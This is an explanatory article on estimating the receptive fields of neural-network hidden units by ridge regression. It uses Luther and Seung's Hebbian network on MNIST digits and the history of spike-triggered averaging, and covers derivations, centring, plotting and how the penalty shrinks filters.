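# Estimating the receptive fields of hidden units by ridge regression

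## What is a hidden unit's receptive field, and why not just look at its weights?

A hidden unit is a part of an artificial neural network that lies between the input and the output. It combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number, its response. In a network that processes images, the unit's receptive field is roughly the image pattern the unit responds to, and researchers usually show it as a small picture.

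One way to estimate a hidden unit's receptive field is by regression. A researcher shows the network many images, records the unit's response to each, and finds the coefficients, one per pixel, that best predict the responses. Ridge regression also penalizes large coefficients. The coefficients form a linear filter, and the sum of the pixels, each multiplied by its coefficient, approximates the unit's response.

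We can read a hidden unit's weights directly from the network and plot them as a picture without estimating anything, as many papers do. Whether that picture shows what the unit responds to depends on the unit's other connections and on how the unit turns its input into a response.

### A small network and its images

Luther and Seung (2022), in *Kernel similarity matching with Hebbian Networks*, trained a network with one layer of units, 800 in the version discussed here. Each unit connects to every pixel of the image, and the strengths of these connections are the unit's feedforward weights, w, one per pixel. The units also inhibit one another through lateral connections, L, so a strong response in one unit lowers the responses of the others. During training, the inhibition between two units grows with the correlation between their responses, so units that tend to respond to the same images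 come to suppress each other most.

For a given image, each unit gets a feedforward drive, which measures how well the image matches the unit's weights. In the simplest version of the network, the drive is a dot product, the sum of each pixel times its weight. Inhibition from the other units subtracts from the drive, and the unit settles at the value where the two balance. That value is its response, y. The 800 responses together form a new description of the image, which a later stage such as a classifier can use. In that sense the units are hidden, even though they are the network's last layer.

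The images come from MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each 28×28 pixels. Researchers commonly train on 60,000 and test on the other 10,000. Saglietti, Gerace and colleagues (2018) used this split in *From statistical inference to a differential learning rule for stochastic neural networks*, and they report an average brightness of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Most of each picture is black background. Luther and Seung cropped four pixels from every side, leaving 20×20, so their network has 400 inputs and each unit has 400 feedforward weights.

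A list of 400 weights has one entry for each pixel, so it can be displayed as a 20×20 image. The pixels are far from independent. A pen stroke covers several neighbouring pixels at once, so a lit pixel usually has lit neighbours. Pixels near the corners are nearly always dark.

### Weights drawn as pictures

Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis (2018) state the common practice most plainly in *Deep learning systems as complex networks*: the receptive field of a unit in the first hidden layer "is just the visual representation of the weights". They arrange the unit's 784 weights in a 28×28 square and show the lowest weight in black and the highest in white. Their network, a deep belief network trained on MNIST, has three hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. Units in the deeper layers have no direct connection to the pixels, so the picture for a second-layer unit is the sum of all the first-layer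 pictures, each multiplied by the weight between its first-layer unit and the second-layer unit. Pixel i of the picture for second-layer unit l is Σⱼ wᵢⱼ wⱼₗ, where j runs over the first-layer units. The third-layer pictures are built from the second-layer pictures in the same way.

The resulting pictures look sensible, with blobs and small strokes in the first layer and edges and digit shapes in deeper layers, though some units yield only a blur. Testolin and colleagues rely heavily on these pictures, grouping the units in each layer by how similar their pictures are and treating units in the same group as having a similar function. They also concede that a picture may lack a clear interpretation.

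Looking at the weights is well justified for the first layer of a deep belief network. The network is built from restricted Boltzmann machines, which have no lateral connections, so the probability that a first-layer unit switches on depends on the image only through the weighted sum of the pixels. This probability rises with the sum, so the weights fully determine which images the unit prefers.

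The justification is weaker for second-layer units. A first-layer unit turns its weighted sum into a probability through an S-shaped curve, but the formula for the combined picture replaces that curve with a straight line. Once a first-layer unit is almost certain to be on, a still better match barely increases what it passes upward, whereas its contribution in the formula keeps growing in proportion. The picture of a second-layer unit is therefore an approximation, and Testolin and colleagues do not measure how close it comes to the unit's actual responses.

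Saglietti and colleagues draw the weights of 1,000 hidden units in the same way, but make a stronger claim by calling each picture the unit's "optimal stimulus". This is imprecise even for a unit that only sums weighted pixels. If every pixel can range from black to white, the image with the largest sum is fully white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. The weight picture has the largest sum only among images with the same total energy (the same sum of squared pixels). The term has another problem in one of their two experiments, which used only excitatory connections and a "winner-takes-all" scheme of inhibition that held the hidden layer's average activity at 0.2. Under such a scheme, a unit's response depends on how strongly the image drives its competitors, which the unit's own weights don't show.

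Part of the trouble is that the term "receptive field" came to machine learning from neuroscience with more than one meaning. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, say it usually means the region of stimulus space that makes a neuron fire, and more generally the neuron's preferred stimulus, the stimulus that draws the largest response. Park and Pillow (2011), in *Receptive Field Inference with Localized Priors*, use it to mean a linear filter that describes how the neuron sums its inputs across space and time. A picture of the weights is also called a receptive field.

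### Weights, average and filter

It is safer to talk about the vectors themselves. People regularly confuse three vectors associated with a unit in an image network, because each has one entry per pixel and looks plausible when displayed as an image.

The feedforward weights, w, are the strengths of the unit's direct connections from each pixel. The response-weighted average, ⟨yx⟩, is what the images look like when the unit responds. We compute it by multiplying each image x by the unit's response y to it and taking the mean over all images. If the response is negative, as it can be in an artificial network, the image enters the mean with a minus sign. The linear filter, s, is the vector whose dot product with the image best predicts the response over all images. Luther and Seung call it the "linearized response".

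A toy case shows how far apart they can be. Take images of only two pixels, left and right, each either dark (0) or lit (1). Unit A has a weight of 1 on both pixels. Unit B has a weight of 1 on the right pixel and none on the left, and B inhibits A with strength 1. To keep the arithmetic short, A does not inhibit B. Ten images, in which the two pixels usually go together, give these responses:

| Lit pixels | Number of images | Drive to A | Response of B | Response of A |
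|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Left only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A responds whenever the left pixel is lit, regardless of the right one, because B cancels whatever the right pixel contributes. The filter is therefore (1, 0), and here it predicts every response exactly. A's weights are (1, 1), which alone would suggest that A responds equally to both pixels. The response-weighted average is (0.5, 0.4). Its second entry is large even though the right pixel has no effect on A, because the right pixel is usually lit when the left one is, and so is usually lit when A responds.

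The filter differs from the weights because of lateral connections. Without B, A's response would be the sum of its pixels, and regression on these ten images would return the weights, (1, 1). The average differs from the filter because the pixels are correlated. If the two pixels varied independently around zero with equal variance, as in white noise, the average would be proportional to the filter. Park and Pillow state this condition for recordings from neurons. If a unit simply adds up its weighted pixels, has no lateral connections and receives white noise as input, the three vectors differ at most in scale, and it doesn't matter which one we draw. But MNIST digits are very different from white noise, and a network such as Luther and Seung's has lateral connections by design.

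The toy units are linear, meaning that their responses are weighted sums of the pixels, but many real units are nonlinear. Most versions of the network that Luther and Seung trained compute the drive with a nonlinear measure of similarity between image and weights. No filter predicts such a unit's response perfectly. Regression still returns the best linear approximation, but unlike the weights, that approximation can depend on which images are used in the fit. The same unit may therefore have one filter for digits and another for white noise.

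The complete set of weights, with the lateral connections and the rule for computing responses, determines every unit's responses. In the toy case, anyone can work out from the wiring that B cancels the right pixel. But one unit's feedforward weights are not enough on their own, and with 800 units that all inhibit one another, nobody can work out the cancellation by eye.

### Where the filter came from

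Physiologists have never been able to draw a neuron's weights, because the brain's complete table of connections isn't known, as it is for an artificial network. Barrett and colleagues count this among the main differences between neuroscience and the study of artificial networks. Physiologists can instead present a stimulus and record the neuron. Hubel and Wiesel used this approach in 1959, when they found that certain neurons of the visual cortex, the simple cells, respond to edges at particular places in the visual field.

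Experiments of that period mostly used simple stimuli chosen by the experimenter, so they could only reveal responses to patterns someone had thought to try. In 1968 de Boer and Kuyper described an alternative for the auditory system that used random noise as the stimulus. The experimenter plays the noise, records each spike (the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals), and averages the stretches of noise that came just before the spikes. Features of the noise that don't affect the neuron's firing tend to average out, and the result is called the spike-triggered average. The procedure is also called reverse correlation because it works backwards from the response to the stimulus that preceded it. Marmarelis and Naka applied white-noise analysis to a chain of neurons in 1972, and by the late 1980s physiologists had used the method on simple cells in the visual cortex.

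The spike-triggered average is the response-weighted average applied to a neuron's spikes. It is calculated by counting the spikes in each short interval, multiplying the preceding stimulus by that count, adding up the products, and dividing by the total number of spikes. Replacing the count with an artificial unit's response and dividing by the number of images instead gives ⟨yx⟩. When stimuli are correlated, both averages mix what the neuron or unit responds to with whatever tends to accompany it, as happened with the right pixel above. The remedy is to correct the average for these correlations, and Park and Pillow point out that this corrected or "whitened" average is the same thing as linear regression. They list "reverse correlation" as another name for it, so a reader who meets that term has to check whether the average was corrected.

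Physiologists knew that a filter of this kind is an approximation. The textbook chapter *Neural Encoding II* notes that firing rates calculated directly by reverse correlation are only a linear estimate of a neuron's response, then describes methods for adding nonlinear effects such as a firing threshold. Schwartz, Pillow, Rust and Simoncelli, in a guide to spike-triggered methods, describe a neuron by a small set of linear filters whose outputs combine nonlinearly. They demonstrate the estimation on simulated neurons, whose true filters are known and can be compared with the estimates, a check that no recording from a brain allows.

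Modellers have since used the procedure to study artificial units in their own right, which is much easier. A unit like those in Luther and Seung's network gives the same response every time it receives the same image, and a computer can run through all 70,000 digits with no risk of losing the cell. The procedure is useful even when the weights can be read directly because, as the toy case shows, a unit inhibited by its neighbours can respond to something quite different from what its weights depict. When Luther and Seung computed filters for their digit network, they saw strokes in some units that were not plain in the pictures of the feedforward weights.

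## How is the filter computed and drawn?

Luther and Seung (2022), in *Kernel similarity matching with Hebbian neural networks*, the preprint of their paper on the digit network, computed every filter with one formula:

s = (0.1 I + ⟨xxᵀ⟩)⁻¹ ⟨yx⟩

As before, x is an image and y is the unit's response to it. The angle brackets mean an average over images, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula gives the solution to a least-squares problem.

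### Deriving the formula

Least squares measures how far the filter's predictions, s·x, fall from the responses by the average squared error, ⟨(y − s·x)²⟩. Ridge regression adds a penalty, the ridge constant ρ times the sum of the squared coefficients, so the quantity to minimise is

E(s) = ⟨(y − s·x)²⟩ + ρ|s|²

Multiplying out the square gives

E(s) = ⟨y²⟩ − 2 s·⟨yx⟩ + sᵀCs + ρ sᵀs

where C = ⟨xxᵀ⟩ is the second-moment matrix. The filter comes outside the averages because it is the same for every image. The gradient of E, which lists its slope with respect to each coefficient, is −2⟨yx⟩ + 2Cs + 2ρs. At the minimum every slope is zero, so

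(ρI + C)s = ⟨yx⟩, and therefore s = (ρI + C)⁻¹⟨yx⟩

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) checks the second derivatives to show that the point where the gradient is zero is a minimum, rather than a maximum or a saddle point. For any non-zero vector v, the curvature of E in the direction of v is proportional to ⟨(v·x)²⟩ + ρ|v|². The first term is never negative and the second is positive when ρ is positive, so E curves upward in every direction and has exactly one minimum. Without the penalty, E may have many minima. For example, if a pixel is dark in every image, its row in C contains only zeros, and any coefficient on that pixel predicts the responses equally well.

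The factor ⟨yx⟩ is the response-weighted average, and C corrects it for correlated pixels. The entry in row i and column j of C is the average product of pixels i and j, so it is large when the two are often lit together, and the diagonal holds each pixel's average squared brightness. Multiplying by the inverse removes the part of the average that is due only to correlations between pixels. *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* illustrates the need for this correction with a simulated neuron and strongly correlated noise. The average was biased away from the neuron's true filter, towards the direction in which the stimuli varied most. The remaining term, ρI, adds the same amount to every diagonal entry, which limits the size of the coefficients.

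In the two-pixel example, C has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it. With ρ = 0, the formula turns unit A's average, (0.5, 0.4), into the exact filter, (1, 0). With ρ = 0.1, it gives (0.7, 0.2), so the penalty distorts the estimate even where a perfect filter exists.

Physiologists use the same estimator on real neurons. In *Temporal variability of spectro-temporal receptive fields in the anesthetized auditory cortex* (2014), Meyer, Diepenbrock and colleagues present it for recordings from gerbils and call it ridge regression. They note that researchers often choose the constant by cross-validation, testing candidate values on data left out of the fit. Luther and Seung set the constant to 0.1 for all their digit networks.

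### The procedure

The responses appear only in ⟨yx⟩, so C is the same for every unit. For a network with 400 pixels and 800 units, a researcher can place the 800 response-weighted averages side by side as the columns of a 400×800 matrix B and find all the filters from one equation, (ρI + C)S = B. Each column of S is then one unit's filter. The steps are:

1. Freeze the network. Luther and Seung's training adjusts w and L after every batch of 64 images, and a filter describes one fixed network.
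2. Choose the images and fix the pixel scale, for instance 0 for black and 1 for white.
3. Run the images through the network and record every unit's settled response. It is important to record the response and not the feedforward drive, because a filter fitted to the drive would leave out the inhibition from other units.
4. For each image, add the products of all pairs of pixels to one running total, and the products of every pixel with every response to another. Divide both totals by the number of images to get C and B.
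5. Add ρ to each diagonal entry of C and solve the linear system for all 800 columns together.
6. Reshape each column of 400 numbers into a 20×20 picture, keeping the pixel order of the input.

Step 3 is quick in this network. Luther and Seung show that the units' final responses are weighted sums of the drives, so there is no need to simulate the units inhibiting one another until they settle. The weights come from inverting the matrix of lateral connections, after adding 0.001 to its diagonal for numerical stability.

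C has 160,000 entries, of which 80,200 are distinct because the matrix is symmetric, and B has 320,000. Step 4 takes most of the computation. For all 70,000 images, building C takes about 11 billion multiplications and building B takes 22 billion, whereas solving the system takes about 150 million. An ordinary computer can do this easily, and the images can be processed in batches, which avoids storing 56 million responses. *Linear Model and Extensions* shows that a single decomposition of the inputs works for every penalty, so comparing several values of ρ doesn't require repeating most of the calculation.

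Copying the value 0.1 into standard software can give the wrong filter, because the right constant depends on whether the squared errors are averaged or summed. Luther and Seung average them, as does the finance paper *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026), whereas the textbook sums them. Getting the same filter from a summed error requires multiplying the constant by the number of images, which turns 0.1 into 7,000 for the full MNIST set. Using 0.1 with a summed error would leave the fit almost unpenalised.

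Pixel scale has a similar effect. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every entry of C is 65,025 times larger and a penalty of 0.1 has little effect. *The tuning of tuning*, a study of how neurons adapt, avoids this by setting the penalty to a multiple of the average diagonal entry of its correlation matrix.

Some programs also rescale the inputs automatically. The R function lm.ridge divides each input by its standard deviation, fits the coefficients, and then converts them back to the original scale. This is a poor choice for digits because a corner pixel that is lit in only a handful of images would count as much in the fit as one in the middle of the picture, and a pixel that never varies would cause a division by zero. The textbook uses this scaling for convenience but notes that it may be unwanted when the inputs have concrete meanings, as pixels do.

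### Centring and the intercept

Luther and Seung's formula has no constant term, so it predicts a response of zero to an all-black image, whatever the unit's real response. Regression more commonly fits y ≈ b + s·x, with an unpenalized intercept b. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* restates the standard result that this is equivalent to subtracting the mean from every input and from the response, fitting without an intercept, and then recovering b. *Convex Reparameterization and Self-Concordant Algorithms for Multivariate Regression with Covariance Estimation* (2026) states the equivalence for many responses fitted at once, as with 800 units.

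Centring the data replaces C with the covariance matrix Σ = C − mmᵀ, where m is the mean image, and ⟨yx⟩ with the covariance between the response and each pixel. The intercept is then the mean response minus s·m. A centred fit always predicts the mean response for the mean image, as *Maximum Likelihood Ridge Regression* (2022) points out, but a fit on raw moments generally does not.

Work on neurons often assumes that stimuli are centred, with a mean of zero. *Matching Pursuit Analysis of Auditory Receptive Fields' Spectro-Temporal Properties* gives the same formula as Luther and Seung under this assumption. White noise usually has a mean of zero already, so centring it makes no difference. Centring can matter a lot for digits, because their pixels are never negative and their mean image is far from blank.

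A unit that ignores the image shows what can go wrong. Suppose it responds with the same number, c, to everything. Its response-weighted average is cm, a copy of the mean image. Write A for ρI + Σ, so that ρI + C = A + mmᵀ and the equation to solve is

(A + mmᵀ)s = cm

Try a filter of the form s = kA⁻¹m, where k is a single number. The left-hand side becomes k(1 + mᵀA⁻¹m)m, which equals cm when k = c/(1 + mᵀA⁻¹m). The filter is therefore

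s = cA⁻¹m/(1 + mᵀA⁻¹m)

For a unit whose activation is always c, the filter computed without centring is nonzero unless c or the mean image is zero. The regression has no intercept, so it approximates the constant using the ink that every digit contains. The drawn filter is the mean digit after the correction for correlations, and a viewer could easily mistake its structure for something the unit detects. With centring, the filter is zero and the intercept is c.

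Another way to include an intercept is to give every image an extra pixel that is always lit. *Interpretable Kernels* (2025) notes that the ridge penalty then applies to the intercept as well. On the ten two-pixel images, with ρ = 0.1, the three treatments give these results for a unit that always responds 1 and for unit A:

| Treatment | Constant unit: filter | Intercept | Unit A: filter | Intercept |
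|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw moments, no intercept | (0.50, 0.50) | none | (0.70, 0.20) | none |
| Extra pixel, always lit | (0.08, 0.08) | 0.83 | (0.66, 0.16) | 0.08 |
| Centred data | (0, 0) | 1.00 | (0.65, 0.15) | 0.10 |

When the filter is computed from raw moments, the constant unit appears to add up both pixels. Its filter predicts the right response when both pixels are lit, half that response when one is lit, and zero when neither is. The extra pixel removes most, but not all, of this error.

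Unit A's raw and centred filters differ by 0.05 at each pixel, which also follows from the constant-unit formula. For any unit, the raw-moment filter equals the centred filter plus bA⁻¹m/(1 + mᵀA⁻¹m), where b is the intercept of the centred fit. The raw filter therefore contains the constant unit's pattern in proportion to b. Computing b for every unit is an easy way to check which units have nearly the same picture under both methods, since these are the units with b close to zero.

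Luther and Seung's network is a reason not to centre the inputs, although *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (2025) recommends centring in general because otherwise the means of the inputs influence their estimated effects. The drive to a unit in this network is |w||x|(cos θ)^α, where θ is the angle between the image and the unit's weights, and α, the kernel exponent, is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles |x| without changing the angle, so all the drives double, and so do the responses. A blank image therefore produces no response. A filter without an intercept has both of these properties, and adding an intercept would remove them.

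This makes omitting the intercept more natural, but it doesn't guarantee that the two methods agree. For example, suppose a unit's response is the absolute difference between two pixels, which also scales with brightness and is zero for a blank image. If we show it three images, with the left pixel lit, the right pixel lit, and both lit, the responses are 1, 1 and 0. Without a penalty, fitting these responses with an intercept is exact and gives the filter (−1, −1), while fitting them without one gives (⅓, ⅓). The two filters have opposite signs, and neither shows that the unit responds to a difference. The fit with an intercept doesn't have to be zero for a blank image because the data don't include one.

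When α = 1, the units are linear and output zero for zero input, so only the penalty can make the raw and centred filters differ. They could differ more at higher α, but Luther and Seung do not report centred filters. Raw moments are a defensible choice for their network. Centring is the safer default for networks whose units have bias terms, because those units can respond to a blank image.

### Drawing the filter

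A picture of a filter should show which coefficients are positive and which are negative. Testolin and colleagues' scheme runs from black at a unit's lowest weight to white at its highest, so the shade of zero varies from picture to picture. Zero is almost black if the weights run from −0.1 to 0.9, and almost white if they run from −0.9 to 0.1. A scale from −M to M, where M is the largest coefficient in absolute value, always gives zero the same neutral colour. Luther and Seung coloured unit responses in a similar way in a smaller experiment, with grey for zero, red for positive and blue for negative. However, a single extreme coefficient can make M so large that all the others look nearly neutral. Capping the scale below the extremes makes the others visible again, but the largest coefficients then look equal.

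M can be set separately for each filter or once for all of them. With separate scales, every filter fills the whole colour range, so a unit that barely responds looks as strongly tuned as the most active one, and noise can look like fine detail. A common scale preserves the differences in strength but may hide real structure in the weaker filters. *The tuning of tuning* divides each filter by its length, which makes shapes easier to compare but discards strength. Printing M beside each picture restores the missing information, and printing the variance explained shows how well the filter predicts the unit's response.

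The overall sign of a filter may be arbitrary. Luther and Seung point out that when α is odd, reversing the sign of both a unit's weights and its responses leaves the training objective unchanged. Training can produce either version, and the filter's sign reverses with the responses, so a bright stroke on a dark ground and a dark stroke on a bright ground can depict equivalent units. For their plots of the responses, they chose the sign that makes each unit's mean response positive. This works well for α = 3, where a unit's large responses nearly all have the same sign. It is less meaningful for α = 1, where the responses spread roughly evenly around zero and a slight imbalance determines the sign.

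When α is even, flipping the sign of a unit's weights alone doesn't change its responses, because an even power removes the sign of the cosine. The filter depends on the responses, so the picture of the weights can come out inverted relative to it. An overall reversal between the two pictures can therefore be ignored for such a unit.

Enlarging a small picture can also change how it looks. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, which describes a spiking model of the visual cortex, enlarges its 16×16 filters to 160×160 by bilinear interpolation. This method fills in new pixels by blending neighbouring values. It makes the picture more pleasant to look at, but it also softens abrupt changes between adjacent pixels, which are often the first sign of a noisy estimate. Drawing each coefficient as a plain square keeps those changes visible.

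Few papers have room for 800 pictures, so the author has to choose which units to show. Luther and Seung show a subset and do not explain how they picked it. If an author picks the clearest examples, a figure can show a row of eight stroke-like filters even if the network has no others. A random sample better shows what is typical, but it can miss less common kinds. If a tenth of the units are of one kind, a random sample of 25 will include none of them about 7% of the time. A figure that compares filters with weights should also show both pictures for the same units, in the same order.

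## What does the regularisation term do to the filter?

The regularisation term is the ρI in the ridge formula. Without it, the formula inverts C itself, which is impossible if any pixel is dark in every image. Neighbouring pixels cause a milder version of this problem because they are usually lit together, and we can tell which of them a unit depends on only from the few images in which they differ.

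*Lecture notes on ridge regression* (van Wieringen, 2015) gives an example from genetics, in which a regression predicts the activity of one gene in breast tumours from four measurements of another gene. Two of the four measurements have a correlation of 0.91, so the regression can't estimate their separate effects precisely. The standard errors of their coefficients are 0.38 and 0.30, compared with 0.06 and 0.08 for the other two.

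### Shrinkage along the eigenvectors of C

The effect of ρ is easier to see if we describe images by patterns instead of single pixels. C has as many perpendicular eigenvectors as there are pixels. Each eigenvector v is an image pattern that C only rescales, so Cv = μv, where μ is its eigenvalue. If v has length 1, then μ = ⟨(v·x)²⟩, the average squared amount of that pattern in the images. For digits, broad patterns such as ink across the middle have large eigenvalues, while fine alternations between neighbouring pixels and rarely lit pixels near the border have small ones. A pixel that is always dark is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero.

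Inverting C replaces every eigenvalue with its reciprocal, so a small eigenvalue becomes a large multiplier. Adding ρI raises every eigenvalue by ρ and doesn't change the eigenvectors.

Suppose a unit is exactly linear, with y = a·x. Its response-weighted average is then ⟨yx⟩ = Ca, and the ridge filter is (ρI + C)⁻¹Ca. Write a as a sum of eigenvectors, a = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. Multiplying by C multiplies component j by μⱼ, and the inverse divides it by μⱼ + ρ, so

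s = Σⱼ [μⱼ/(μⱼ + ρ)] aⱼvⱼ

The factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 for patterns whose eigenvalue μ is far above ρ, one half when μ = ρ, and close to 0 when μ is far below ρ. *Ridge Regularization* (Hastie, 2020) derives the same shrinkage of the coefficients, and *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) gives the same factor for the predictions. Both sum the squared errors instead of averaging them, which multiplies both μ and ρ by the number of images and leaves the factor unchanged.

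The formula also holds for a nonlinear unit if a stands for the filter that regression would return without a penalty. If the unit is linear, this unpenalised filter is also its true filter.

Where the eigenvalue μ is zero, the ridge filter is also zero, whatever the unit's weights. Blank corners in a filter may therefore mean only that no digit in the images extended into them. A pixel that is fully lit in one image out of 1,000, independently of the other pixels, has an eigenvalue of 0.001, so with ρ = 0.1 its value in the filter is about 1% of its true coefficient.

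### Two correlated pixels

Take two pixels for which C has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, and a unit that reads only pixel 1, so its true filter is (1, 0). The eigenvectors point along (1, 1), the sum of the pixels, with eigenvalue 1.9, and along (1, −1), their difference, with eigenvalue 0.1. The true filter is half of each: (1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1). Shrinking the two parts separately gives these estimates:

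| ρ | Factor for the sum | Factor for the difference | Estimated filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | (0.725, 0.225) |
| 1 | 0.655 | 0.091 | (0.373, 0.282) |
| 10 | 0.160 | 0.010 | (0.085, 0.075) |
| Very large | near 0 | near 0 | proportional to (1, 0.9) |

The unit gets no input from pixel 2, yet the coefficient on pixel 2 grows at first as the penalty gets stronger. This happens because the penalty applies to squared coefficients, so splitting the weight between the two pixels reduces it. The filter (0.5, 0.5) has half the penalty of (1, 0), and it predicts nearly as well because the pixels are nearly always equal. Hastie points out that ridge regression pulls the coefficients of correlated inputs towards each other and gives identical inputs identical coefficients.

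When ρ is much larger than every eigenvalue of C, C hardly matters in ρI + C and the filter is approximately ⟨yx⟩/ρ. Meyer and colleagues note both limits for recordings from neurons: an infinite penalty gives the spike-triggered average, up to scale, and a penalty of zero gives ordinary regression. So a large ρ undoes the correction for correlated pixels. If a hidden unit depends on only one small spot, its estimated filter spreads over all the pixels that tend to be lit along with that spot. On digits these can cover a whole stroke or more, and a viewer might mistake the result for a template. The filter also shrinks overall, but a picture drawn on its own colour scale doesn't show this.

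A small ρ has the opposite problem. Ridge regression was designed for noisy data, and an artificial unit has no noise in the usual sense. But a nonlinear unit leaves a remainder, the part of its response that no filter predicts, and in any finite set of images the remainder correlates by chance with some of the patterns. If it behaves like independent noise with variance σ², Hastie's variance formula, rewritten for averaged errors over n images, gives the uncertainty of the filter along eigenvector j as

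(σ²/n) μⱼ/(μⱼ + ρ)²

Without a penalty, the variance of the estimate along the jth eigenvector is σ²/(nμⱼ), which becomes very large when the eigenvalue μⱼ is small. In the two-pixel case, the estimate of the difference has 19 times the variance of the estimate of the sum. Setting ρ = 0.1 cuts the variance of the difference estimate to a quarter, but also shrinks its expected value to half the true difference.

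On real images the unstable patterns are mostly fine ones, so an underpenalised filter tends to look speckled. Park and Pillow describe the same effect for natural scenes. These have little power at high spatial frequencies (they vary little from one pixel to the next), so the corrected average often contains a lot of high-frequency noise. But speckle isn't always noise. An exactly linear unit has no remainder, so any fine detail that the images can reveal in its unpenalised filter is real, apart from rounding errors.

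Hastie shows that the ridge penalty has approximately the same effect as fitting an ordinary regression to many copies of each image, with random noise added to each copy and the original response kept. In the averaged form, the noise has variance ρ at every pixel. For ρ = 0.1 its standard deviation is 0.32, which is large compared with the images' average brightness of 0.13 on a 0–1 scale. Noise of that size obscures fine differences between neighbouring pixels, so the regression has to rely on patterns that extend over many pixels.

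### What 0.1 does to digits

Whether a penalty of 0.1 is large depends on the eigenvalues, and those depend on the pixel scale, which Luther and Seung do not state. On a scale of 0 to 255, the penalty hardly matters. If each image were rescaled to length 1, the eigenvalues would add up to 1, so at most nine of them could exceed 0.1. The filter would then be close to the response-weighted average in all but a few directions. A scale of 0 to 1, which is common for MNIST, gives the penalty an effect between these two.

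How much of that scale the penalty affects depends on the spectrum, the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Levi and Oz studied the spectra of image collections in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets* (2023). *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), which discusses MNIST among such collections, summarises their findings as roughly ten large eigenvalues, then a bulk that falls off as a power of the rank i, then a long tail of small ones. For real datasets the decay in the bulk was no steeper than i^(−1.5).

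That shape and the average brightness give a rough estimate of the eigenvalues of C. An average brightness of 0.13 over 784 pixels gives a total of about 102 per image, nearly all of which should fall inside the 20×20 crop. The eigenvalues sum to the average total of the squared brightnesses, which is at most about 102 because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never increases it. The largest eigenvalue is at least about 26, because the uniform grey pattern alone reaches 102²/400. The other 399 therefore sum to at most about 76.

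If those 399 fell off as 1/i, about 115 of them would exceed 0.1, and if they fell off as i^(−1.5), about 45 would. These estimates are crude, since a power law describes only the bulk, but they put the halfway point between the 45th and 115th of the 400 patterns. On a 0–1 scale, ρ = 0.1 therefore removes less than half a percent of the broadest pattern and more than half of about 300 finer ones.

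Luther and Seung's linear network hints at how weak the finest patterns are. Training pushes the dot products between the network's outputs to match those between the images, so the two spectra should agree, but the outputs have only about 200 non-zero eigenvalues. Incomplete training may be part of the reason there are so few.

A penalty of 0.1 is not unusually heavy. When the only worry is numerical trouble in the inversion, Hastie suggests a constant of 0.001, or perhaps 0.001 times the largest eigenvalue. By the estimate above, 0.1 is between 0.001 and 0.004 times the largest eigenvalue, so it is close to the penalty needed just to prevent numerical trouble. It still alters most of the filter's components because the eigenvalues of images span such a wide range.

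### The penalty as a prior

Ridge regression also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose each coefficient has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ², and the responses contain Gaussian noise of variance σ². The ridge filter is then the most probable filter given the data. Hastie shows that the penalty is σ²/τ² when the squared errors are summed, so ρ = σ²/(nτ²) when they are averaged.

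A fixed ρ therefore implies a prior that narrows as the number of images grows. With ρ = 0.1 and n = 70,000, the prior standard deviation τ is σ/84. A fixed belief about the coefficients would instead require lowering ρ as n grew. With ρ held at 0.1, extra images reduce the noise in the filter but not the shrinkage, so in the two-pixel example no amount of data moves the estimate from (0.725, 0.225) to (1, 0).

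The Gaussian prior is also a poor description of most receptive fields. A filter drawn from it looks like television static, because it has no tendency for neighbouring coefficients to be similar or for distant ones to be zero. Neuroscientists usually know more than that about a neuron. Park and Pillow compared ridge regression with three more informative priors:

- A smooth prior makes nearby coefficients correlated, with the correlation falling off with distance.
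- A sparse prior gives every coefficient its own variance, and fitting drives many of those variances to zero.
- A localised prior, their own proposal, allows large coefficients only within some region of the picture and some range of spatial frequencies.

Empirical Bayes sets the strength and shape of each prior, including the ridge constant, by choosing the values that make the recorded responses most probable, averaged over all the filters the prior allows.

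The localised prior gave the smallest error for five of six simulated filters, each tested with 1,600 samples of correlated noise. The sixth filter was white noise, for which the ridge prior is correct, and the smooth and localised priors did no better than ridge. Park and Pillow also varied the amount of data for one of the simulated filters, a striped patch typical of simple cells. To reach the same error as the localised prior, ordinary and ridge regression needed over four times as much data with white noise stimuli, and 20 to 30 times as much with stimuli correlated like natural images.

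The gains on real neurons were smaller but still large. For 16 simple cells in monkey visual cortex, ordinary regression needed five times as much data as the localised prior to predict new responses equally well, and the smooth prior needed 1.7 times as much. For six retinal cells, with one minute of recording and 2,500 coefficients to estimate, the squared error was 18 times larger for ordinary regression than for the localised prior, and 6.6 times larger for ridge. The error was measured against an ordinary regression on 20 minutes of data, because the true filters are unknown.

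These numbers don't carry over directly to a network. A minute of spikes from a noisy cell carries far less information than 70,000 images with an exactly repeatable response to each, and a prior matters less when data are plentiful. The ridge prior is also preferable when the question is whether a network's units have local, smooth filters, because a prior that favours such filters biases the answer towards yes. Park and Pillow's method partly guards against this, because the fitted region widens when the data show no locality and the prior then becomes the ridge prior.

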